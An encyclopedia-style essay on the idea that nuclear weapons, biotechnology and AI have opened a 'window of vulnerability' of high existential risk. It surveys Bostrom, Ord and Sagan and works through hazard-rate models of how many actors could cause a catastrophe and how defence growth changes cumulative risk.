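# Windows of vulnerability: the claim that powerful technologies have put humanity in a period of unusually high existential risk

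## What a window of vulnerability is

In the study of threats to human survival, a window of vulnerability is a period that begins when a civilisation has, or will soon have, a technology it could use to destroy itself, and ends when it has adequate protection against that technology. Since the mid-twentieth century, some scientists and philosophers have claimed that humanity is in such a period. Most say that nuclear weapons opened the window and that engineered pathogens or advanced artificial intelligence are most likely to make the danger worse. Many also expect the danger to fall to a low level if humanity survives this period.

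The disaster in question is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could otherwise have become. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not count. A supertechnology is a technology whose misuse or failure could cause such a catastrophe. The usual candidates are advanced biotechnology, AI, and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules).

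### An invented case: "easy nukes"

Nick Bostrom's 2019 article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the clearest illustration of the two edges, a thought experiment that starts from real events. On the morning of 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in his newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. Physicists later established that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom changes that one fact and imagines that sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough.

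Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could not have. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the expelled students and professors would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Physicists in other countries would have discovered it themselves. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have mustered the will to confiscate glass and batteries, though bits of glass would have remained scattered across the landscape for a long time. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, there are police raids on private homes, paid informers, and on-the-spot executions of anyone caught with forbidden materials. In his pessimistic scenario, order breaks down entirely, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, and the fighting may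 end only when nobody is left who can build a bomb.

The window of vulnerability here opens with the discovery. Bostrom describes two ways it could close. Some later technology may make it reasonably affordable to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or society may regress until it can no longer produce them. Regression is a poor way to close the window, because the survivors would remember what the glass and metal could do, and the window would reopen as soon as their descendants relearned how to make sheet glass and generators. If neither happens, the world is, in his phrase, "permanently vulnerable". He adds that it may be impossible to develop a technology that protects against nuclear weapons.

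No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, only nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows, no non-state group ever has. This is partly due to treaties, but Bostrom attributes much of it to luck, because nothing in the physics known in 1933 guaranteed that nuclear bombs would be hard to build.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom generalises the thought experiment by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, it is the claim that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities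 that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

That condition is roughly the present world order, and it has three features:

1. States cannot watch and intercept their own inhabitants reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to do something that almost everyone abhors.
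2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Motives vary as widely as human motives do. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom says it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

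The urn is a slightly misleading image because researchers do not draw from it blindly. They choose what to work on, funders choose what to pay for, and people can often foresee an invention years before anyone can build it, as Szilard did. To the extent that people can choose the order in which inventions arrive, they can try to develop protections before the dangers, in which case a window might never open. Bostrom puts more weight on policing and global governance than on steering research.

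Bostrom defines "devastation" as at least the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. With eight billion people alive, that means 1.2 billion deaths, which is far worse than any war on record but well short of extinction. He chose this threshold because a disaster of that size would already justify drastic countermeasures, which he wanted to discuss. He also mentions an existential-risk version of the hypothesis but does not pursue it. Anyone who cites the article as support for a window of *existential* risk needs that stricter version, which the arguments for the weaker one do not establish.

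Bostrom's cases also suggest that whether a dangerous capability is "within reach" depends partly on how many successful attempts it would take to devastate civilisation. He compares two imaginary technologies that each take five semi-skilled people a year of work. The first produces a single bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons. Most cities would plausibly survive, though groups like Aum Shinrikyo or al-Qaeda would become much more dangerous, and he doubts that this counts as a civilisational vulnerability. The second produces a pathogen that can kill billions after release at a single point, and he thinks civilisation would then probably last only a few years.

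To put the trade-off in numbers, suppose that *N* people are able to use a weapon and each has a small chance *p* of deciding to use it and succeeding. The expected number of attacks is then *N* × *p*. For bombs that destroy one city each, *N* × *p* has to run into the hundreds before civilisation is in danger. For the pathogen, a value near one is enough. If one person in ten million were both willing and able, a world of eight billion would contain 800 of them. The chance *p* is not zero, since Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. *N* grows as equipment gets cheaper and instructions spread, so a window can open years after the discovery that made it possible. In "easy nukes", the window opens almost as soon as the discovery is made, but only because everyone already owns the glass needed for the weapon.

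Wider access is one of several ways a window can open. Bostrom also describes technologies that leave destruction in the hands of a few powerful states but give those states a reason to use it, as when a "safe first strike" is possible. Before the mid-1960s, American war planners leaned much more towards hitting the Soviet arsenal first in a crisis. Both superpowers then acquired a reasonably secure second-strike capability, meaning forces that would survive an attack and could answer it, largely because an attacker could not hope to find all of the other side's missile submarines at once. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side fired first might have come through fairly unscathed, or believed it would, and mutual fear could have led one side to attack. In a more diffuse variant, a great many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons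 and the total is ruinous. Bostrom illustrates this with a much more severe form of global warming. Finally, a technology may carry a hidden risk that nobody discovers until it is too late, in which case the catastrophe comes almost as soon as the window opens.

The second-strike example also shows that a danger can shrink through a change in the arrangement of forces, without anybody giving up a weapon. Bostrom describes this sort of change as *stabilising* the world against a vulnerability, which happens when a change in policing, governance or motives keeps the vulnerability from leading to disaster. In his terms, a vulnerability *closes* when protective technology arrives or the dangerous capability disappears. The distinction is less firm than it looks, because he uses "technology" broadly enough to include institutional designs and organisational techniques. In deciding when a window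 ends, it seems best to count any kind of protection that works and lasts.

### From missile silos to supertechnologies

The phrase comes from the nuclear arms race. In the late 1970s American defence analysts, notably Paul Nitze, warned that the newest Soviet land-based missiles carried enough warheads, and were becoming accurate enough, to destroy most of America's thousand or so land-based missiles in their silos. They expected the danger to begin in the early 1980s and last until the United States fielded new, less exposed missiles. This period was the "window of vulnerability". Ronald Reagan used the phrase in his presidential campaign and again in October 1981, when he presented his programme for rebuilding the strategic forces.

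The argument already had the structure that writers on existential risk later borrowed: a threat that arrives at one date, a defence that arrives later, and exposure in between. In April 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, accepted that the silos were vulnerable but insisted on judging the American forces together. A Soviet planner who destroyed every silo would still have had to reckon with the submarines and the bombers, so looking only at the silos would have given the wrong answer about the country. Whether the window was open depended on which defences one counted, and this difficulty has followed the idea ever since.

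The later use differs in what is exposed. Nitze and Reagan worried about one state's weakness before another, and a Soviet planner could have described the same years as an opportunity. When the danger is an engineered pandemic or an uncontrolled AI, everyone is on the same side of the window. (Computer-security specialists use the phrase in a third sense, for the time between the discovery of a flaw in a program and its repair.)

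The longer expression "windows of vulnerability to supertechnologies" can be tentatively traced to *Structure of the global catastrophe* (Turchin, 2008), by Alexei Turchin, a Russian writer on the risks of human extinction. The book's subtitle, *Risks of human extinction in the XXI century*, places the danger within a particular period. The book also had some connection with the Oxford discussion of the subject, since Bostrom's *Parenthetical Word* (2008) appeared in the same volume. *Futurology. XXI Century* (Batin and Turchin, 2012) presents the coming decades as a fork between physical immortality for humans and global catastrophe, with the choice perhaps falling within this century. Such a fork resembles a window of vulnerability but is a stronger claim, because a window can close with humanity safe but still mortal.

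### The time of perils, the precipice and the hinge

Other writers had reached the same idea in different ways. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that technological civilisations on any planet eventually acquire the power to destroy themselves. In his account, some limit how they use that power and survive what he called the "time of perils", while others perish. Philosophers have since used his phrase to name the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will later fall to a low level and stay there.

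In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord dates the start of the period to 16 July 1945, the day of the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, because from about then the risks that people create began to outgrow the risks from nature. He expects the period to end either in an existential catastrophe, which he gives about a one in six chance over the next hundred years, or in existential security, a lasting condition in which the risk is very low. Ord thinks the period cannot last more than a few centuries because such a high level of risk is unsustainable. He is right that a period of high risk must end, since a catastrophe will eventually end it if nothing else does. But that does not support the optimistic part of the claim, that humanity can become protected before a catastrophe happens.

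Sagan and Ord describe a single dangerous period that humanity could get through, but in Bostrom's urn model people keep drawing balls, so one window may close as the next opens, and several may be open at once. A civilisation that has learnt to stop pandemics, for example, may be no safer from AI. These windows form a single time of perils only if the black balls run out, the drawing stops, or humanity eventually builds protections general enough to deal with dangers it has not yet met.

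The phrase "hinge of history" often appears in the same discussions but means something different. Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, wrote near the end of *On What Matters* (2011) that we live during the hinge of history, and that if we act wisely over the next few centuries, humanity will survive its "most dangerous and decisive period". Danger is the probability of disaster, while decisiveness is how much the choices of people alive at the time affect everything afterwards. William MacAskill focuses on decisiveness in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2022), where he asks whether ours is the most influential time there will ever be.

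Danger and influence over the future do not always occur together. A planet in the path of an unavoidable burst of radiation from a nearby star is in extreme danger, but its inhabitants cannot change the outcome. People with a technology that has a hidden lethal flaw are in much the same position, because they don't know there is anything to decide. A generation that wrote a durable constitution for a peaceful world, however, might shape the next thousand years with almost no risk of extinction. A window of vulnerability requires only the danger. People in one will usually have influence as well, since people make the technologies and can build defences against them, but showing this takes a further argument. Someone could also accept that humanity is in a window now and think that some later century will matter more.

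### Four possible histories of risk

The claim that humanity is in a window is one of four simple stories about how existential risk behaves over time.

| History | Before modern weapons | Now | Far future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | low | low | low |
| Always high | high | high | high |
| Risen for good | low | high | high |
| Risen but due to fall | low | high | low |

Only the last row describes a window. The first row fits the view that people have always imagined the end of the world, and that nuclear winter and engineered plagues would leave plenty of survivors. The second is hard to reconcile with humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. Bostrom's permanently vulnerable world belongs in the third.

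The last row is difficult to establish because it agrees with "risen for good" about everything that has happened so far. Two observers could accept the same estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI and still disagree about whether there is a window, because they disagree only about the future. Establishing that there is a window therefore requires both evidence that the present is dangerous and reasons to expect that protection is possible, that people will build it, and that it will last. Writers on the subject have tended to spend far more pages on the danger than on those reasons.

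The rows are also simpler than any real history would be. Risk might have peaked during the Cold War and now be climbing again for other reasons. It might fall for a century and then rise with some unforeseen invention. Whether a risk counts as low also depends on the time span. A one per cent chance of catastrophe in each century leaves only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten thousand years, so the period after a window has to be very safe if humanity is to last long.

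### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on advanced AI, Bostrom drew a further distinction that determines how much the length of a window matters. He calls some risks "state risks" because they come from being in a certain situation and build up for as long as it lasts. The nuclear standoff is an example. Each year that two hostile powers keep missiles ready to launch, there is some chance of a false alarm or a crisis that gets out of hand, so ending the standoff sooner lowers the total risk.

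A step risk comes from making a particular transition. People face it once, and how long the transition takes makes little difference. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the Manhattan Project's physicists, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. The world faced any remaining risk in a single instant in July 1945, when the Trinity test confirmed the calculations. A slower countdown would not have made the test safer, although more checking beforehand might have prevented a mistake.

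Most real windows contain both kinds. A civilisation may face the state risk of nuclear war for decades while it approaches the step risk of building a new and poorly understood machine. Reducing the state risk means leaving the dangerous situation quickly, while reducing the step risk means preparing before the machine is built. For the state risks, the chance of surviving the window depends on how long it stays open and on the hazard rate, which is the probability of a catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet.

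## How the danger adds up over a window

The hazard rate may change from one year to the next, as weapons spread or defences improve, so let *r*(*t*) stand for its value at time *t*. To survive until time *T*, a civilisation has to get through every moment before it. The chances of getting through successive moments multiply, which gives a survival probability of

*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *r*(*t*) d*t*)

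The integral is the area under the hazard curve from the opening of the window to time *T*, and the exponential turns that area into a probability. The cumulative risk, the probability that the catastrophe has happened by time *T*, is 1 − *S*(*T*).

Only the area under the hazard curve counts, so a short and very dangerous window can be as bad as a long and milder one. A hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year for a century and one of 2 per cent a year for a decade both enclose an area of 0.2, which gives a cumulative risk of 18 per cent. A step risk, in which a transition carries a probability *q* of disaster, multiplies the chance of survival by (1 − *q*).

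If every century carried Ord's estimated one-in-six risk, the chance of surviving three centuries would be 5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6, or 58 per cent, so the cumulative risk would be 42 per cent. Over ten centuries it would be 84 per cent. These figures correspond to a risk of only about 0.18 per cent a year, which few people would notice in their own lifetimes, but at that rate the chance of surviving 380 years is about 50 per cent.

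People often add yearly risks together instead of multiplying the yearly chances of survival, but adding is accurate only while the total is small. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* puts the rate of catastrophes that kill a tenth of the population at about 0.002 a year, and multiplies by 25 to get a 5 per cent chance in the next 25 years. This is close to the exact answer of 4.9 per cent. Over 500 years, the same method would give 100 per cent instead of the correct 63 per cent.

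The probability density *r*(*t*)*S*(*t*) describes when the catastrophe is likely to come. It is the chance per year, as estimated at the opening of the window, that the catastrophe arrives at time *t*. It differs from the hazard rate because a civilisation must survive until time *t* to be destroyed then. If the hazard rate is constant, the first year is the most likely date for the catastrophe, even though it is no more dangerous than any other year, because the catastrophe can happen in a later year only if the civilisation survived all the earlier ones. Lifetimes under a constant hazard rate follow the exponential distribution, which is memoryless, as *The LR2 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) notes. A civilisation three hundred years into such a window therefore has the same prospects as it had on the first day.

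An observer who does not know the hazard rate should calculate the cumulative risk differently. If the true risk is equally likely to be zero or one in three per century, the average for the coming century is still one in six. Over ten centuries, however, the cumulative risk is 49 per cent, rather than the 84 per cent that a known risk of one in six would give, because there is an even chance that there is no risk at all. After three quiet centuries, the observer should expect only about an 8 per cent chance of disaster in the fourth. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) traces this effect, in which a mixture of constant hazards looks like a falling one, to work by Frank Proschan in 1963. The estimate falls even though the true risk has not changed, so a long quiet spell can look like a window closing when nobody has built any protection.

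### Many actors, each with a small chance

Suppose that *n* actors, who may be people, laboratories or states, are each able to cause the catastrophe, and that each does so with probability *p* in any one year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them causes it in a given year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over *T* years, then,

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵀ

When *p* is tiny, this is almost the same as a constant hazard rate of *n* × *p*. A hundred laboratories operating for ten years pose the same total risk as ten laboratories operating for a hundred years.

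John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this model to estimate how long a civilisation with advanced biotechnology would last. Astronomers need such a lifetime for the Drake equation, a formula for the number of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending out signals. Sotos has two parameters, *E* for the number of people able to end the civilisation and *P* for the yearly probability that any one of them does it. In the version published in 2019, he describes the first as a measure of how lethal the civilisation's biotechnology is. The second stands for its psychology and social conditions. The mean lifetime is 1/(*E* × *P*), and the median, by which half of all such civilisations have gone, is about 0.69/(*E* × *P*). Working this out for a range of values gives the following medians:

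| | 10,000 able people | 100,000 able people | 1 million able people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P* = 1 in a billion | 69,000 years | 6,900 years | 690 years |
| *P* = 1 in 100 million | 6,900 years | 690 years | 69 years |
| *P* = 1 in 10 million | 690 years | 69 years | 7 years |

Sotos estimated *E* by counting authors in PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. Even with optimistic assumptions about *P*, his model predicted that civilisations would have median lifetimes of decades to centuries. After ten median lifetimes, fewer than one in a thousand would survive. He therefore offered the model as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many planets. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had already argued that every species destroys itself soon after reaching space, when some individual designs a pathogen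 that kills everyone.

The fact that we haven't detected other civilisations is weak evidence for any of this. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) uses it to calculate that such civilisations typically last at most about 5,000 years, but only under optimistic assumptions about how readily intelligent life appears. If intelligence is rare, civilisations can last much longer and still never meet. Most of the entries in the table fit whether intelligence is common or rare.

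The two inputs also differ in quality. Anyone can count authors in PubMed, though writing papers on genetics takes far less ability than ending a civilisation. Nobody has measured *P*, and a tenfold change in it changes the lifetime tenfold. Sotos models the end of *technical* civilisation, which includes a collapse that leaves survivors.

Extrapolating from past attacks gives a very different figure. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) started from the finding that a chemical or biological attack becomes about three times less likely for each tenfold increase in deaths. If that pattern continues, any one attack has about a 0.000014 chance of killing more than five billion people. They assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, which makes the annual risk of extinction about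 1.4 in a million and the median survival time about half a million years.

Sotos's model with a million able people and *P* at one in a billion has a hazard rate 700 times higher than Millett and Snyder-Beattie's extrapolation. Part of the gap exists because they estimated the risk of extinction, which is much harder to bring about than the end of technical civilisation, the outcome Sotos modelled. Without their one-in-ten step to extinction, a factor of about 70 remains, and it reflects a disagreement about whether future attackers will resemble past ones. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called their extrapolation naive. It cannot account for a technology that gives a small group abilities no small group has ever had, and Sotos's model assumes such a technology.

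### A growing number of actors

In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, a draft dated November 2018, Shovelain and Turchin objected that technical civilisations change over time, unlike the one in Sotos's model. To allow for cheaper equipment, they let the number of actors grow exponentially, as *n*(*t*) = *n*₀e^(*kt*), where *n*₀ is the initial number and *k* is the growth rate. They assumed that the number doubles about every two years, by analogy with Moore's law, the long-running trend of transistor counts on chips doubling at about that rate. In their model, the cumulative risk rises from negligible to overwhelming within a few doublings, so the catastrophe most likely falls in a "dangerous decade", which could begin as early as the 2020s.

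They stopped work on the draft in 2018 without finishing it. When one of them later put it online, he wrote that the idea of "hyper-exponential" growth in accumulated risk still held, though he now thought AI and warfare with billions of drones were more threatening than the other dangers. The draft contains three mistakes, so it should be checked before anyone relies on the decade it gives.

The most serious problem is how the yearly risks are combined. The draft has a correct formula, which multiplies together each year's chance of survival, using the number of actors in that year. But for the main graph, Shovelain and Turchin used the formula for a constant number of actors and put in the latest number, as if everyone who has the technology at the end had it from the beginning. One of them left a question in the text about why this would be wrong, and the reason is that somebody who buys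 a laboratory in 2030 could not have misused it in 2020.

Their graph also uses a growth rate of 0.5 a year, which means that the number of actors doubles every 1.4 years and not every two. And their table of results gives a cumulative risk of 0.95 after a hundred steps with a constant number of actors, where their formula gives 0.095. The misplaced decimal point works against their own case, because it makes the world without growth look far more dangerous than it is. (Elsewhere in the draft they correctly say that the same world would take 3,000 years to reach 95 per cent.)

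The hazard rate is *p* × *n*₀e^(*kt*), and integrating it from time 0 to *T* gives (*pn*₀/*k*)(e^(*kT*) − 1). The next table starts from the figures in the paper's constant-actor example, in which a hundred actors each have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing the catastrophe.

| Years since the start | Actors, doubling every two years | Cumulative risk | Cumulative risk if there are always 100 actors |
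|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 1,600 | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| 12 | 6,400 | 17% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 25,600 | 52% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 102,400 | 95% | 2.0% |

The cumulative risk reaches 10 per cent when the area under the hazard curve is 0.105, and 90 per cent when it is 2.303, about 22 times as large. Once growth is well under way, the area increases in proportion to the number of actors, so the risk climbs from 10 to 90 per cent in the time it takes the number of actors to grow 22-fold. That is about 4.5 doublings, or 8.9 years if the number of actors doubles every two years. The curve that Shovelain and Turchin plotted makes the same climb in 5.5 years, so the corrected figure supports their claim of a decade better than their own graph does.

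They were also right that the starting figures matter less than one might expect. If *p* is ten times smaller than supposed, the number of actors has to grow tenfold to make up for it, which takes 3.3 doublings. With a doubling every two years, a tenfold error moves the danger by less than seven years. In Sotos's model without growth, the same error turns a median lifetime of 70 years into one of 700. If the number of able people in his model doubled every two years, the 700 years would shrink to about 16.

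With growth, the density rises at first as the actors multiply, then falls because the catastrophe has probably happened already. It peaks when the hazard rate equals the growth rate *k*, which in the example is near the end of year 17, when the cumulative risk is about 63 per cent. After eight years, a civilisation on the growing curve has a 96 per cent chance of having had no catastrophe, compared with 99 per cent for one whose hundred actors never increased, so its inhabitants could hardly tell from their record which curve they were on.

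Shovelain and Turchin thought the climb might be even steeper. They pointed out that because wealth is so unequal, halving the price of equipment could triple the number of people able to buy it. If prices halved every two years, the climb from 10 to 90 per cent would then take 5.6 years. But the tripling is based on how wealth is distributed among the very rich in the United States, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for equipment that ordinary people can already afford.

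They also let each actor become more dangerous as the technology improves, and concluded that catastrophe could go from unlikely to nearly certain in a single doubling. But their formula for *p* rises so fast that it exceeds 1 before the end of the third year, which is impossible for a probability, and they wondered whether it needed a cap. A more moderate assumption is that *p* doubles every two years, as the number of actors does. The hazard rate then doubles every year, and the climb from unlikely to nearly certain takes about four and a half years, which is fast but not sudden.

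Their draft leaves open how to combine several dangers, such as biotechnology and AI. If the dangers are independent, one adds their hazard rates and then computes the cumulative risk from the total. Adding the cumulative risks instead can give an impossible result. Four independent dangers, each with a cumulative risk of 30 per cent, would add up to 120 per cent, when the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 76 per cent.

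### What the curve takes for granted

The result depends most on the assumed doubling time, because the length of the dangerous period is proportional to it. If the number of people able to cause a catastrophe doubled every ten years, the climb from 10 to 90 per cent would take about 45 years, and there would be no dangerous decade. Shovelain and Turchin based their two-year doubling time on trends in the price of computing and of reading DNA. Neither trend measures how many people could cause a catastrophe, and cheap DNA sequencing does not by itself enable anyone to grow a virus.

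Even if the doubling time is known, the forecast also depends on *p*, which nobody has measured. A thousandfold range of uncertainty about *p* is plausible, and it amounts to ten doublings, or twenty years. Someone who accepted the model could therefore be confident that the dangerous period would be short without having much idea of when it would begin.

The model also assumes that newcomers are identical to existing actors. Righetti (2025) dropped that assumption in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. He estimated that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus for an attack by a lone individual or a very small group, and that the yearly chance of such an attack causing an epidemic was 0.15 per cent. If AI systems coached people through the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody took precautions, the number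 of capable people would rise elevenfold, to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only sevenfold, to about 1 per cent.

It lags because the newcomers are less likely to try. In the scenario with AI coaching, Righetti assumed that about 0.3 in a million able people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try in a given year, compared with 0.06 in a million science graduates and 0.02 in a million of everyone else. His higher estimate has a range of 0.15 to 13 per cent a year, so the sevenfold increase is very uncertain. He counts epidemics from 10,000 deaths upward, so the figures help show how access turns into risk but don't indicate the chance of an existential catastrophe.

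Actors differ in power as well as in motive. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps, each of which a well-resourced actor is more likely to complete. They assumed that there are many weak actors and a few very strong ones. If an attack happens in this model, a powerful actor is probably behind it, because weak actors nearly always fail at some step. When the chain gets shorter, however, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. Counting everyone with some of the necessary skill would therefore overstate the danger while the chain is long, but the hazard rate could jump when a new tool removes a step.

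If governments remain the main source of danger, the exponential curve does not apply, because the number of states hardly grows. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* approvingly cites a complaint by Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson that AI companies concentrate on the lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states and organised groups. By contrast, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of biological attacks mostly to technical difficulty, and holds that many people would be willing to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. The historical record cannot settle this, because attacks would be rare whether people lacked the ability or the wish to carry them out.

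Attacks are not independent, because people copy each other and a war or an ideology may motivate many of them at once. Suppose a window has one successful attack on average. If attacks are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. If they come only in clusters of ten, the average is a tenth of a cluster per window, and the chance falls to under 10 per cent. For a given average number of attacks, copying makes a first catastrophe less likely, but makes a second and a third more likely once the first has happened.

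Dangers may also trigger one another, which raises the risk. *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* models global risks that can each occur by themselves or be triggered by others, and measures how many further risks each one triggers on average. Cyber attacks are fairly likely to occur by themselves but seldom trigger other risks. Failure of global governance is likely to occur and often triggers others. In a network like this, the hazard rate from engineered pathogens would depend on whether governments were working that year, and adding up separate estimates would miss that dependence.

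Exponential growth in the number of actors must also end eventually. World population is too high a limit to make much difference, since in the worked example the cumulative risk passes 90 per cent with only about 80,000 actors. A lower limit would matter a great deal. If the necessary skill is so scarce that growth ends in year eight, at 1,600 actors, the hazard rate stays at 1.6 per cent a year, and the cumulative risk reaches 90 per cent only after about 150 years. That leaves far more time to reduce the danger than if it were concentrated in a decade.

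### When defence grows too

The model leaves out people's responses to the danger, such as learning from accidents and near misses, catching some attackers, and building protections. Shovelain and Turchin did allow that a smaller disaster might halt technological progress before a larger one became possible. The simplest way to include such responses is to replace *p* with *p*e^(−*gt*), where *g* is the rate at which defence grows. The hazard rate is then *pn*₀e^((*k*−*g*)*t*), which rises if *k* is greater than *g* and falls if *k* is smaller.

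If defence grows exactly as fast as access, the two exponentials cancel and the hazard rate stays where it was at the start. Cumulative risk then follows Sotos's slow curve instead of the steep one, reaching 10 per cent after about a century and 50 per cent after nearly 700 years. If defence grows faster than access, the area under the hazard curve is finite, so the civilisation has a real chance of surviving indefinitely. The table below gives the cumulative risk for the same hundred actors, doubling every two years, under several assumptions about defence.

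| Growth of defence | Hazard rate | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | doubles every 2 years | 95% | near certainty |
| Half as fast as access | doubles every 4 years | 16% | near certainty |
| As fast as access, from the start | constant | 2% | 10% |
| As fast as access, from year 10 | constant after year 10 | 34% | 95% |
| Twice as fast as access, from year 10 | halves every 2 years after year 10 | 16% | 17% |

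A defence that merely slows the growth of the hazard rate can only delay the danger. In the fourth row, defence starts to keep pace with access only in year ten, when there are 3,200 actors and the hazard rate is 3.2 per cent a year. The rate then stays at that level, so the civilisation remains at its highest level of risk. To close the window, defence has to grow faster than access for long enough to reverse the earlier rise in the hazard rate. This happens in the last row, where nearly all the danger falls within the first twenty years.

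Each time the number of actors doubles, the defence must halve the proportion of attacks that succeed if it is to keep pace. After ten doublings it must stop 99.9 per cent of the attacks that would have worked at the start, and after twenty, all but about one in a million. Gradual improvement in policing or medicine is unlikely to achieve that for long. A protection that defeats a whole class of attacks at once might, but it would cause a sudden drop in the curve, which a smooth rate of growth in defence represents badly.

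## Whether the risk is higher now than before

The formulas above require a hazard rate to calculate cumulative risk. If humanity is in a window of vulnerability, that rate must be well above the one earlier generations faced. Before 1945, hardly anything except natural hazards threatened the whole species, so the comparison begins with the natural rate of extinction.

### The natural baseline

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to estimate the rate of extinction from natural causes. That length of time reflects every natural hazard, known or unknown. Listing hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes and adding up their chances of killing everyone could miss a hazard that nobody has discovered.

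"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" assumes that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes has been constant. Fossils from Ethiopia show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the rate had been 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, which supports only modest confidence that the rate is below that. If the estimate instead starts from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a bound of 1 in 870,000 a year.

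These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. Other evidence is consistent with a lower rate. Even on a high estimate from the fossil record, a typical mammal species has about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out in any year, and asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth only about once in six million years. Supervolcanic eruptions may occur every 17,000 years, which would exceed the 1-in-87,000 limit if each one killed everybody. But humanity survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

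The ceilings apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk, so they put no limit on the risk from nuclear weapons. If modern life has made a natural hazard worse, the ceilings can be used to calculate how much worse it must have become to reach a given level of risk. For example, if natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending the species, modern conditions must have multiplied the danger by at least fourteen.

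### Baum's objection

Seth Baum, who directs research at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thinks modern conditions may have raised the risk from natural hazards. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022), he accepts that natural hazards nobody could survive must be rare, but argues that the long survival of early humans is poor evidence about how a globally connected civilisation would fare.

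Solar storms are his clearest example. A storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph systems, and estimates of the frequency of storms that size range from once a century to once in 500 years. On those figures, humans have lived through 400 to 2,000 of them, nearly all without harm, because there was no electrical equipment to damage. A storm like that today could disable power grids, satellites and pipelines, and surviving the earlier ones is no evidence that civilisation would cope. Similarly, a disease that wiped out one isolated band of hunter-gatherers might have left no trace, while the same disease could now spread by air travel.

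Baum is concerned with the collapse of civilisation at least as much as with extinction, and his conclusions about the size of these risks are tentative. His objection is a good reason not to dismiss natural hazards, but it doesn't suggest that the present is as safe as the past. If solar storms have become dangerous because people depend on electricity, then technology has raised the risk. Other changes have lowered it. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the academic literature, reports that astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 per cent of asteroids more than a kilometre across. Ord puts the chance that one of that size hits Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000.

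### What survival since 1945 is worth

Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, but this record is too short to distinguish between Ord's estimate of existential risk, one in six per century, and no risk at all. The calculation that gave a ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year for natural extinction gives a much weaker ceiling of 2.8 per cent a year when applied to these 81 years, about fifteen times the rate Ord's estimate implies. At Ord's rate, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without an existential catastrophe was 86 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there was no risk.

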